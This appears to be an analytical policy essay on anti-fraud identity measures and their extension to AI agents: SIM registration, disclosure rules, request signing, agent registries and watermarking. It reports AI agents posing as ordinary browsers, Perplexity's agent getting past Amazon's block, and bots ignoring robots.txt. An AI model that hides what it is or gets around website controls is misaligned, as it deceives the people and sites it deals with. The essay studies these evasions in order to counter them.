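More than 150 countries require people to register prepaid SIM cards, usually by showing identification. In 2016 the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, said there was no empirical evidence that registration directly reduces crime. Mexico introduced a national register in 2009 and abandoned it about three years later, after concluding that it had not helped prevent or prosecute the crimes it targeted.

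These findings mostly concern crimes such as extortion and kidnapping, where a criminal may need just one phone. Someone running fake accounts in bulk needs thousands of phone numbers, so making each one slightly harder to get could have a much larger effect. The Cambridge prices are consistent with this, but a comparison between countries can't prove it.

Governments have also acted against the suppliers. In April 2025 the United Kingdom banned SIM farms, which hold thousands of cards for this purpose. In October 2025 Europol shut down a network tied to 49 million fake accounts (ThaiCERT, *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide*). The network was linked to about 3,200 fraud cases in Austria and Latvia, with losses of over $5.25 million. The average loss, roughly $1,600, would pay for about 6,000 American verifications.

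Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, and by September 2025 the sellers had stopped offering Russian numbers but still sold numbers from other countries. A ban on SIM farms also leaves sellers able to offer foreign numbers, but it doesn't burden ordinary phone users, because few of them own large numbers of SIM cards.

### Money mules pass the check honestly

Criminals can also get around identity checks by using money mules, people who move criminal money through their own accounts, knowingly or not. Some mules do it for a fee, and others are tricked by a fake job advertisement or a romance scam. The mule's name, address and documents are all genuine, so the bank's checks don't identify the fraudster.

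*Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025) studied £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds Bank over eight weeks in 2024. Lloyds funded the research. About 60% of the accounts were more than a year old, and about 20% were more than five years old. So in most cases the bank had done its account-opening checks long before the account was involved in fraud.

Westmore and Owen infer that criminals prefer established accounts, but this doesn't quite follow. Most customers of an old bank have probably had their accounts for more than a year. If more than 60% have, new accounts are over-represented among the mules. A new account could still be a useful warning sign, even though looking only at new accounts would miss most mules.

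Nearly 28% of the money the mule accounts received left within 15 minutes, and another 25% left within the hour. Less than 15% remained after a day. Being able to trace the mule is therefore of limited use to a victim who doesn't notice the fraud until the evening. Holding suspicious payments for a few hours would probably help more than checking the mule's identity again, although it would also delay some legitimate payments.

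Fraudsters also favour certain payment firms. According to Britain's payments regulator, smaller payment firms handled just over 8% of the country's instant bank transfers in 2023 but received 53% of the fraudulent ones. The regulator counted only small firms that were among the largest recipients of fraud, which partly explains the gap. Even so, the pattern resembles the one among American phone companies and supports the same remedy, close supervision of a few firms.

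Anyone who sells access to AI agents could face the same problem. Identity checks would stop some fraudsters from opening accounts under invented names, but a recruit could still open an account in their own name and hand it over.

### What everyone else pays

Compliance spending of $200 billion a year, the low end of the range, comes to about $25 for every person on earth. Banks pay it first and presumably pass much of it on to their customers. Compliance also has indirect costs. Fracassi and colleagues found that a country's cross-border trade fell by 3.7% on average in the four years after its FATF review, but foreign direct investment rose by 8.1%, perhaps because investors trusted a cleaner financial system.

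Some customers lose their accounts. British banks closed 343,000 accounts in 2021/22, up from 45,000 in 2017, according to an Institute of Economic Affairs study quoted by the Center for Freedom and Prosperity. Both organisations campaign for less regulation, and the totals do not show how many of these customers were honest or how many closures were due to money laundering rules. But a bank can be fined for keeping a criminal and rarely suffers for dropping an honest customer, so banks probably drop too many honest customers.

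Banks have also cut off other banks, mostly in poorer countries, that rely on them for international payments. *Blame Game* argues that officials only began to reconsider the rules seriously once this happened. Earlier complaints that the rules were unfair or ineffective had less effect.

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed letting American banks concentrate on their riskiest customers, with regulators acting only on serious or systemic failures. This could spare many harmless customers, if banks can tell who they are. The experiment with shell companies suggests they may not be able to, because banks barely scrutinised risky customers more closely than others, even though international standards already called for it.

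Identity checks are hardest on people who cannot prove who they are. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. A careful fraudster can buy or borrow an identity document more easily than many of these people can get their first one.

Everyone who shows a document has to trust the company that stores it. In 2022 Optus, an Australian phone company, disclosed a breach that exposed the numbers of identity documents belonging to about 2.1 million people. Australia's photo ID rules help make fake accounts more expensive there, but they also give phone companies a reason to collect identity documents. Fraudsters can use stolen details to pass identity checks elsewhere, so a badly protected store of documents can make false identities cheaper.

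## Do disclosure rules reach agents that are meant to pass as human?

Disclosure rules require less than identity checks, which are meant to establish who is behind an account. Under a disclosure rule, an operator can stay anonymous as long as nobody mistakes the agent for a person.

An agent can disclose to people that it is an AI, for example at the start of a phone call or in a label on a chat window. It can also identify itself to websites through data that its user never sees. Disclosure to people matters most for agents that hold conversations, and disclosure to websites matters most for agents that browse and shop.

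Without disclosure, people have few other ways to tell that they are talking to an AI. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a human and an AI at the same time, then picked which one was human. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. Much stronger models have appeared since.

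Websites have more clues, depending on which method of identification the agent's maker uses.

| Method | How it works | If the claim is false | If the agent makes no claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared name | Each request carries a line of text naming the browser or bot | The site sees nothing unusual, since anyone can type any name | The request looks like a person's browser |
| Published addresses | The maker lists the internet addresses its agent uses | A known name arrives from an unlisted address | The site has nothing to compare |
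| Signature | The maker signs each request with a secret key | The signature fails the check | The request is unsigned, like nearly all others |

Published addresses don't work for an agent that runs on the customer's own computer, because its requests come from the customer's home connection.

### Most agents do not announce themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documents 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Companies that sell agent-building tools to businesses generally leave disclosure to those businesses.

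Only seven agents identified themselves to websites with a stable name and a published list of IP addresses, and only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. Six used names like the Chrome browser's and connected from home or local addresses, so their traffic resembled a person's. The makers of one agent, Browser Use, advertise that it browses "like a human".

AI Agent Index's *Further Details* explains that these counts come from public documents and not from testing the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose without saying so anywhere. The European disclosure duty also took effect seven months after the cut-off date. Still, these products come mostly from well-known companies with no wish to defraud anyone, and most had no documented disclosure.

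*Do AI Assistants Actually Respect Your robots.txt?*, a small test by the trade publication Search Engine World, looked at behaviour instead. It asked each of 12 AI assistants to summarise two pages, one of which was off limits to bots under the website's robots.txt file. Only ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity did not fetch the forbidden page. Those three and Mistral's assistant identified themselves honestly, though Mistral's fetched the forbidden page. Five others looked like ordinary browsers. This was one round on one website, but it suggests that a site owner who counts AI visitors by their declared names will miss many of them.

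### Instructions that bots can ignore

The instructions in that test were in a file called robots.txt, which tells bots which parts of a website to avoid and how long to wait between page requests. Like the evil bit, the file has no enforcement behind it and works only if the people running the bots choose to comply.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran a controlled experiment on a busy university website. They started with a permissive robots.txt file and then introduced three stricter ones, each for two weeks. The first specified a 30-second wait between pages. The second allowed most bots into only one section of the site, and the third disallowed the whole site for most bots. The table shows how far some bots complied.

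| Bot | Owner promises to obey? | Wait 30 seconds | One section only | Fetch nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| HeadlessChrome (a browser run without a screen) | Unknown | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Average, weighted by visits | | 62% | 31% | 26% |

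Average compliance fell as the instructions got stricter, partly because many bots were already waiting 30 seconds without being asked, which inflated compliance with the more lenient instruction. Two of the bots in the table obeyed the strictest instruction perfectly, while others ignored it almost completely. A promise to obey was a useful but unreliable sign of compliance. Applebot's compliance was only 4% despite such a promise.

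Impostors were probably responsible for some of the breaches. For 18 well-known bots, nearly all visits came from one network and a few came from others, which suggests that somebody else was using the bot's name. The other networks accounted for only 33 of Googlebot's 9,103 visits and 381 of 15,132 for Baiduspider, a Chinese search engine's bot. The university's own filters may have stopped other impostors earlier, but impostors can still explain only part of the disobedience. The experiment also provides little evidence about bots that give no recognisable name, which are presumably the worst behaved.

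### Laws against hidden bots

California has had a bot-disclosure law, SB 1001, since July 2019. It forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the law.

A breach of a disclosure rule should be easier to prove than the harm the rule is meant to prevent, as with drink-driving limits. California's law loses most of this advantage because a prosecutor must show that the operator meant both to mislead people about the bot and to deceive them about what it was telling them. A prosecutor who can prove both can probably prove ordinary consumer fraud. The law also doesn't require social media platforms to act as gatekeepers by looking for bots.

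California's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation of the bot law under the state's general unfair competition law. If the state has ever done so, the case attracted very little attention. After seven years, we can conclude that the bot law deters few operators, although some honest companies may have added a label because of it.

Political advertising is a better test of whether people disclose when they have a reason not to, because its sponsors are usually easy to identify and have lawyers. Before the November 2026 midterm elections in the United States, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, found 220 political videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70% of them did not disclose this, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The videos ranged from replacements for stock footage to a fabricated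 monologue by a candidate for the Senate in Texas.

The 70% figure measures nondisclosure, which is not always illegal. State laws differ, and many cover only deceptive depictions of real candidates, so a campaign that generates a picture of a wheat field may not have to label it. Still, the figure shows how little advertisers disclose voluntarily, even when a regulator could easily find them.

### What disclosure costs an honest seller

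Sellers have a strong reason not to disclose that a caller is a chatbot. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from a human or a voice chatbot. Some chatbots disclosed what they were before the conversation, some later and some never. The undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient human workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start cut the purchase rate by almost 80%.

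The customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic, although it followed the same script. Disclosure had a smaller negative effect when it came later in the call and when the customer had experience with AI.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) later confirmed the label's negative effect in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*. Messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but people felt less heard once they learned that an AI had written the messages.

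Two other studies limit the finding:

- Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt (2022), in *Trust me, I'm a bot*, found that disclosure reduced trust when the service was important to the customer. When the chatbot failed to solve the problem, however, disclosure helped, presumably because customers expect less of a machine.
- Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, studied people who use AI in their work. Those who admitted it lost trust, but those whom somebody else exposed lost even more.

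So concealment most benefits a seller who expects the conversation to go well and does not expect to be caught. The 80% figure is also old and comes from one company's unsolicited sales calls. Many more people have used AI since then, so the figure may well be lower now.

Taken at face value, though, the figure means that concealment multiplies sales by nearly five. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an undisclosed agent makes a sale on one call in five and each sale earns $10. A call is then worth $2 to the seller without disclosure and about $0.41 with it, so the seller gains about $1.59 per call by not disclosing. With a $2,500 fine, a chance of punishment of about one in 1,600 per call would cancel that gain. Very modest enforcement could therefore keep a solvent company honest, but some is needed, because without it a company that obeys loses customers to competitors that don't.

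No realistic penalty will make a fraudster disclose that the caller posing as a victim's grandson is an AI agent. Disclosure would make the call useless, and the fraudster is already committing a serious crime, so a fine for failing to disclose adds almost nothing to the expected punishment.

### How an agent can sign its requests

Because declared names are so easy to fake, several internet companies have backed a system called Web Bot Auth, which lets websites verify them. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on it in 2025. It works roughly like this:

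1. The company behind an agent creates a pair of matching cryptographic keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a standard location on its own web domain.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software attaches a signature made with the secret key. The signature covers the name of the website and an expiry time, and the request says where to find the public key.
3. The website, or a security company that protects it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
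4. If the signature is valid, the website knows which domain the agent belongs to. It then decides whether to admit the agent, limit it or refuse it.

As with call signing, a signature shows who vouches for a request but not the agent's purpose. It also doesn't name a legal person, which would require the kind of registry discussed in the next section. A fraudster can sign every request correctly from a cheap domain, just as spammers can authenticate their own mail.

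At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in the Index that signed its requests. Companies that check signatures have adopted the system faster than agent makers have. Cloudflare, Akamai and Amazon's cloud business, which all protect other companies' websites, support it, and Visa has built a scheme for shopping agents on it.

The main objection also concerns that list of companies. Most website owners will never write their own policy on agents. They will accept their security provider's settings, and Cloudflare alone handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites. If such a company keeps a list of approved agents and treats all others with suspicion, OpenAI will have no trouble getting on the list, but a student with a home-made agent will need the company's permission to use much of the web.

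Defenders of the standard can reply that it is open, that anyone can publish a key, and that sites can do the checking themselves. They can also point out that the alternative hurts small developers too, because websites already block unfamiliar visitors based on their addresses and behaviour.

The objection applies to how unsigned agents are treated by default, not to signatures themselves. If a missing signature has no consequences, honest makers have little reason to sign. If websites refuse unsigned agents, the few companies that write the default settings gain a lot of power over who can use the web. Slowing service for unsigned agents, or limiting their purchases, would give honest makers a reason to sign without shutting out the student.

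### Can a website compel an agent to identify itself?

Amazon has tried in court to enforce its Conditions of Use, which require AI agents to identify themselves. According to a letter from Amazon's lawyer to the AI company Perplexity (Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*), Amazon noticed in August 2025 that Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, was shopping in its store under the name of Google Chrome. Perplexity refused to identify the agent, and Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, according to the letter, Perplexity released a new version that got past the block.

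Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, describing Comet's visits as a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called the legal threats bullying. It also argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. The judge found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order and then threw it out on 4 August.

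The appeals court's reasoning depended on who was accessing Amazon. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Comet software runs on the customer's own computer. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions about what to do next, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The court therefore held that the customer was accessing Amazon, with the agent as a tool, and that Perplexity was not.

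The judges explicitly limited this ruling to the hacking laws and the facts before them (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). In a footnote, they added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The court left the decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

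Amazon then turned to contract law, filing an amended complaint against Perplexity on 21 September. It had also just begun to block Muse, a Meta assistant that, according to Amazon, does not identify itself while browsing. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Meta had refused a request to remove Amazon from the product.

So a website can require agents to identify themselves and block those it catches failing to do so, but Amazon has not yet established that it can make an agent's developer comply. A claim based on terms of service is also most straightforward against the customers who accepted them. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman worries that people could unintentionally run serious legal risks if more websites set up such contractual barriers. The burden would then fall on ordinary shoppers who use agents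 to find products.

Amazon detected both agents although neither identified itself. A company with Amazon's resources can do that, at some expense, but a small shop probably can't, so a signature would be more useful to the small shop.

The case also shows why honest agents hide their identity. Educated Guesswork, a technical blog, separates three complaints in Amazon's lawsuit: Comet has security flaws that endanger customers, it deprives them of Amazon's personalised shopping experience, and it presents itself as Chrome. The first is a good reason for a website's owner to want to know about an agent, while the second is largely a commercial interest. If Comet had identified itself from the start, Amazon could have blocked it for either reason. As with Luo's chatbots, an agent that identifies itself gets worse treatment than one that doesn't.

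A right for websites to demand that agents identify themselves would be easier to defend if it came with limits on refusing agents for purely commercial reasons. Without those limits, websites will use the right against competitors, and developers will keep looking for ways around it.

### When disclosure helps without the adversary

Disclosure still helps people decide how far to rely on an honest company's agent, and a regulator can find and fine such a company if it doesn't disclose. A law meant to secure this benefit should require disclosure without making prosecutors prove intent to deceive.

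Signatures can also help websites block agents that impersonate well-known ones. If ChatGPT Agent signs all its requests, a website can reject any unsigned request made in its name, whether or not the impostor cooperates. This helps websites that give well-known agents special privileges, and it keeps those agents from being blamed for what impostors do. But it doesn't stop an agent from posing as a person using Chrome.

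Disclosure rules reach an agent meant to pass as human only if a missing disclosure is suspicious. As the Bayes example showed, this requires nearly all honest agents to disclose and a channel with no human users, which rules out ordinary websites and phone lines. A payment or ordering service built only for software could meet both conditions if it required signatures from launch, before it had any unsigned customers to lose.

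On an ordinary phone call, a disclosure rule does nothing to protect the victim of an impostor, and it may even make a machine that doesn't disclose what it is seem more human. A bank would protect its customers better by telling them to hang up and call back on a number they already have, which works equally well against a human fraudster.

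## Would registration stop an operator who does not register?

Web Bot Auth ties an agent to a web domain, while registration would tie it to a person or company that a victim or a court could find. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, includes registration in the legal infrastructure that other rules on AI will need. But an adversary does not want to be found, and will stay off the register if doing so has no consequences. Four recent designs differ mainly in how much an unregistered agent can still do.

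### The AI AGENT Act

Warner's bill is mostly about competition. Large platforms have commercial reasons to keep out shopping agents they do not control, as Amazon did with Perplexity's, and the bill would require them to let those agents in.

The June discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would require platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers to maintain an interface through which agents can shop, post and change settings on the same terms as the users they act for. An agent's provider would have to register with the FTC before the agent used this interface. Registered agents would have to protect users' data, put users' interests ahead of their own, and keep real-time records of what they do. The FTC could deregister a provider that broke these rules, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

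An unregistered agent would lose its right to the interface but could still use the platform. The draft AI AGENT Act says only that platforms "may" refuse unregistered agents, and a platform has to detect an agent before it can refuse it. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Sen. Mark Warner's office says that only registered agents could get onto large platforms, and that this would keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that operate the user's own browser, which is how Perplexity's agent shopped at Amazon.

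Registration might not involve much checking either. The draft lets the FTC accept providers' own statements and gives it, or an approved certification body, 180 days to evaluate them. It doesn't clearly require providers to wait for the result before getting access. A fraudulent provider might therefore operate as a registered one for six months, much as dishonest phone companies wrote their own entries in the Robocall Mitigation Database.

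Senate records show that Warner introduced the bill, S. 5051, without co-sponsors on 21 July 2026 and that it went to the Commerce Committee, where it appears to remain. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### A number plate that businesses may ignore

Hadfield and colleagues propose a pseudonymous identifier for agents, an idea that came out of a two-day workshop with 25 participants in August 2026. An agent registers with an independent registry, which ties the agent to a legal person and issues the identifier. Like a number plate, the identifier means little to a stranger, but the registry can trace it to that person.

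A business dealing with the agent can ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask the registry for parts of the agent's profile. The profile might list the AI model the agent uses and what its owner has authorised it to do. The registry, or another neutral party, would hold sensitive details in escrow and release them only through a legal process after the agent caused harm.

The proposal by Hadfield and colleagues needs no new law, so it is easy to start, but each business decides whether to check for an identifier. An unregistered agent could still deal with any business that does not ask for one. Hadfield and colleagues want stricter requirements for risky activities, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials.

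An agent without an identifier can be harder to spot than a car without a number plate, because it can look like a person using a browser.

### Limited liability in exchange for registering

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, borrows from company law. People register companies partly because the law then limits their personal liability for the company's debts, and Werbach would offer operators of agents a similar bargain. There are three tiers:

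- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration also records the agent's function, who is responsible for it, what data it may use and how autonomous it is, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). In return the operator gets legal protections, which courts could withdraw in cases of abuse.
- Full registration adds a surety bond, which is a guarantee of money that injured parties can claim, and an agreed procedure for settling disputes.

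An operator who stayed off the register would lose only these protections. Limited liability matters to a company with assets but is worthless to a fraudster with nothing a court could seize. Werbach's incentive therefore attracts honest operators but does not affect adversaries unless someone else insists on registration, as insurers might. Werbach expects the registry to give insurers the information they need to cover agents, and the resulting market to keep the scheme going without government mandates.

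### One identity per device

Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, tries to make identities scarce by tying each one to a piece of hardware. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and the organisation has not endorsed it. Enrolment at the two strongest levels works roughly like this:

1. A registrar, which is a company that enrols agents, checks the manufacturer's certificate for a security chip in a computer or for a separate security token.
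2. The registrar sends a challenge that only that chip or token can answer.
3. It computes a fingerprint from the chip's built-in key or the token's serial number.
4. A central registry checks whether any identity has ever used this fingerprint. If none has, the agent gets a permanent identifier.

An operator who wants 1,000 of these identities needs 1,000 devices. The weaker levels include keys that exist only in software, which an operator can create without limit. Every credential includes its level, so the scheme hinders an operator only where a business requires one of the top two levels.

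The registry limits how many strong identities someone can have, but it does not record who operates an agent.

### An operator who wants 1,000 marketplace accounts

Suppose a fraudster wants 1,000 agents to open accounts on a large online marketplace and sell goods that do not exist. Without a registration rule, the fraudster needs 1,000 phone verifications. At the average American price of $0.26, these cost $260, and each account the marketplace closes costs another $0.26 to replace.

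| Design | What unregistered agents can still do | What 1,000 registered agents need | What happens when the marketplace catches one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Use the site through a browser until the marketplace spots them | One registered provider | The marketplace can refuse an agent after repeated fraud; the FTC can deregister the provider and so cut off all its agents |
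| Pseudonymous identifier | Deal with anyone who does not ask for an identifier | At least one registrant | A legal process can reveal the registrant |
| Werbach's framework | Everything, without the legal protections | 1,000 identifiers, plus bonds at the full tier | Victims can claim on the bond |
| Hardware identity | Deal with anyone who does not demand a strong identity | 1,000 devices at the top levels | The device can never get a new identity; the other 999 carry on |

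If the marketplace treats unregistered agents like any other user, the fraudster pays $260 under all four designs. The designs add a cost only if the marketplace requires registration and can tell agents from people.

Suppose it can. Under the AI AGENT Act, the fraudster could become a registered provider or, more simply, a customer of an honest one. In the second case, the marketplace would see a reputable agent, and the honest provider would have to identify the fraudster among its customers. The fraudster would still need 1,000 marketplace accounts, because the draft gives agents no more access than their users have.

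A bond could cost much more. If the marketplace required full registration and a $1,000 bond for each agent, a fraudster with 1,000 agents would need to put up $1 million. An honest operator would post the same bond but get it back, so each agent would cost only the lost interest, or $50 a year at 5%. The fraudster would lose the bond of every agent the marketplace caught. If each agent stole an average of $300 before being caught, the fraudster would lose money, but at $5,000 the fraud would still be profitable. A company that guaranteed the bond for a fee would also have a reason to investigate the applicant.

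With hardware identities, 1,000 tokens at an assumed $50 each would cost $50,000, nearly 200 times the price of the phone verifications. But a fraudster who already controlled hijacked computers might be able to use their chips. Spammers once paid at most about 20 cents for such a computer, so 1,000 would have cost at most about $200. Not every hijacked computer has a suitable chip, and the fraudster loses the identity when the owner removes the malware. Even so, as with proof of work, criminals could use other people's hardware while honest operators pay for their own.

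### Straw registrants

The cheapest way onto a register of people is usually to use a straw registrant, who signs up in their own name, knowingly or not, while someone else controls the agents. As with money mules, the identity check does not reveal the fraudster.

Suppose a fraudster runs 1,000 agents, a straw registrant costs $100 (an invented price), and the marketplace catches 1% of the agents each day. If the marketplace closes only the accounts it catches, the fraudster can register all 1,000 agents under one straw registrant, at a one-time cost of ten cents per agent, and replace the ten lost each day.

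If the marketplace instead closes every account with the same registrant, the first catch ends all 1,000. The fraudster might respond by spreading the agents over more straws, but this saves nothing. Let s be the price of a straw, d the daily chance that the marketplace catches any one agent, and k the number of agents per straw. A straw then lasts 1/(kd) days on average. During that time it supports k agents, so it buys 1/d days of work by one agent, whatever k is. The cost is therefore

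s·d per agent per day,

or $1 with these numbers. A thousand agents would cost $1,000 a day, whether the fraudster put them all under one straw or gave each its own.

So the link between agents matters more than the name in the registry, because a marketplace that knows which agents share an owner can impose this cost without learning who the owner is. Hadfield and colleagues do not say whether their registry would reveal this link. If the marketplace had to go through a legal process to get it, the fraudster might finish before the answer came. A registry could solve this by confirming that two identifiers share an owner while keeping the owner's name in escrow.

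They also call their identifiers "pairwise". In existing login systems, this word means that each website sees a different identifier for the same person, so that websites can't link their records of that person. This protects privacy, but it would let a seller banned from one marketplace start afresh at the next.

Closing linked accounts together is also dangerous for honest companies. If the marketplace wrongly flags one agent in 10,000 each day, a company with 1,000 agents has nearly a 10% chance each day of losing all of them. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act is more cautious. It lets platforms refuse an agent that "repeatedly" facilitates fraud and holds a provider responsible for a pattern of violations. This protects honest companies from single mistakes, but it also lets fraudsters commit a few violations before they face consequences.

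### Stolen credentials, copied agents and lax registries

An adversary could avoid registering by stealing a registered agent's credentials, in which case the registry would point to an innocent operator. Drake's design makes a stolen access token useless on its own, because the agent must also prove that it holds the matching key. This does not help if the adversary controls the agent's computer, since malware there may be able to use the key without copying it. Drake acknowledges this problem and leaves it to other security measures.

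An operator can also duplicate an agent in seconds. If 1,000 copies share one identifier, the marketplace cannot tell which copy committed fraud, though it can see that 1,000 accounts were opened under that identifier and set a limit. If every copy needs its own identifier, the registry has to record agents that may exist for a fraction of a second. Hadfield and colleagues say that an identity system must track which agents were copied from which, but they do not specify how.

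*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a registry of companies that AI agents run and people own. The registry would store each company's public keys. An agent that holds a company's key could issue limited permissions to helpers, and anyone dealing with a helper could check the signature against the registry within milliseconds. The company would be responsible for whatever its key authorised, however many copies did the work, so no one would need to count them. But an operator could still use a straw registrant as the company's owner, and the history of company-ownership registers suggests that the owner's name may be missing or false.

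A fraudster could also pick a registry that doesn't check who its registrants are. ICANN, the body that oversees internet domain names, leaves the details of registrants' identity to each registry, according to its founding chair, Dyson, in *A critical and timely question*. If agent registries compete for customers under similarly loose supervision, some will probably check less to attract them.

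Marketplaces could refuse identifiers from careless registries, just as American carriers must refuse calls from phone companies that are missing from the Robocall Mitigation Database. Marketplaces should judge a registry by its record rather than its country, because American firms did badly in the shell company experiment.

Drake would allow only one central registry, because a single device could get an identity from each if there were two. But many competing registrars would enroll the devices, and a dishonest one could enroll devices that do not exist. Drake acknowledges that the central registry could not detect this by itself and sets no limit on the damage. The proposed remedies are audits and the removal of bad registrars, which is also how the FCC deals with bad phone companies.

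### When a list of the trusted is enough

A registry can still be useful if no adversary joins it. *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) describes the FTC's list as a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents", and such a list does not need to include adversaries.

Suppose the marketplace holds new sellers' earnings for 30 days but pays registered agents of established businesses immediately. It doesn't need to identify fraudsters to do this, because they wait like any other unknown seller, and most of their buyers will complain about missing goods before the money is released. Honest sellers have a reason to register because it spares them the wait. As more of them do, the marketplace can be stricter with unregistered sellers while burdening fewer honest ones.

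Registration affects operators who don't register only if unregistered agents are treated worse by default. If a marketplace already pays all new sellers immediately, an agent gains nothing by registering. The same is true of a small shop that accepts any order with a valid card, or a person who answers calls from strangers. Singapore's registry of text-message senders avoids this problem by labelling unregistered senders.

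### What honest operators would give up

The June draft counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so a hobbyist whose home-made agent orders groceries through a large platform's interface would have to register and take on the same duties of care and record-keeping as a large company. Self-certification would keep the paperwork light, but it also makes the registry easy to cheat. A lighter tier for people with one or two agents would make more sense, since so few agents are no use to a fraudster who needs 1,000. Drake's free software identities serve this purpose, provided that businesses accept them for small transactions.

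It is unclear whether the draft covers open-source developers. It applies to anyone who "operates or offers" an agent, and publishing an agent's code might count as offering it. A developer could then be answerable for a pattern of violations by strangers. The pseudonymous identifier avoids this problem because it ties an agent to the person it acts for rather than to the author of its code.

Escrow is a reasonable but incomplete compromise on anonymity. A neutral party can keep names from marketplaces, but it still holds names that a thief or a hostile government may want. Hadfield and colleagues recommend collecting little data and setting clear rules for its use. They also warn of the burden on people who would have to prove that they are not agents. Drake's central registry stores no operators' names, but its identifiers are permanent, and Drake accepts that they could indirectly expose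 the person behind an agent. Permanent identifiers can also affect people who buy used computers. If the chip already belongs to a stranger's agent, the buyer can enrol only at a weaker level.

Large companies could turn registration into a barrier to new competitors. Warner's office gives the opposite prediction in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), where it says that start-ups will compete on equal terms with the biggest firms. The June draft has some provisions to support this:

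- A platform that refuses an agent on security grounds must explain why and give the provider time, provisionally 14 days, to fix the problem.
- The provider can appeal to the FTC.
- No certification body may get most of its revenue from a single provider or platform.

These are good protections if the FTC is fair. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that the draft can rely on the agency's fairness, because the Supreme Court has upheld the president's power to dismiss the commissioners of independent agencies. An administration could then favour friendly companies when deciding who stays on the register.

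### What has anyone built?

Only Drake's design exists as working software. It is in beta, and Drake runs both the registrar and the two services listed as accepting its identities, an email provider and a chat platform for agents. The registrar has enrolled agents at all five levels, but it still uses an older procedure for security chips. Drake has tested the new procedure, which would enforce one identity per chip, only in a proof of concept on four chips.

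The other three designs have not been built, although the workshop proposal would reuse existing standards for signatures and permissions. Goodman adds that the AI AGENT Act would require reliable records of what agents did and why, which nobody can yet produce. She does not think this rules out the Act, because a law can push companies to develop the technology.

None of the four has faced fraudsters with money at stake. A trial could measure the effect by tracking what grey-market sellers charge for a registered agent, as the Cambridge researchers did for fake accounts. If the price settled near $0.26, the price of an American phone verification, registration would add almost nothing to an adversary's costs.

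## Does watermarking catch people who want to deceive?

Unlike registration, watermarking doesn't require the operator to do anything. But it exposes a deceiver only if they used a generator that adds watermarks, the watermark survived until the material reached its audience, and someone checked for it.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it often has several good candidates for the next one. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, use this freedom to hide a pattern:

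1. Before each choice, the software combines the previous token with a key to produce a number.
2. This number determines a random split of the model's vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, so the lists change from one token to the next.
3. The software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The model then picks green more often when several tokens would do. When only one fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the change makes almost no difference.
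4. A detector that has the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model.

A person writing without the key will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The detector calculates how far a text departs from that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

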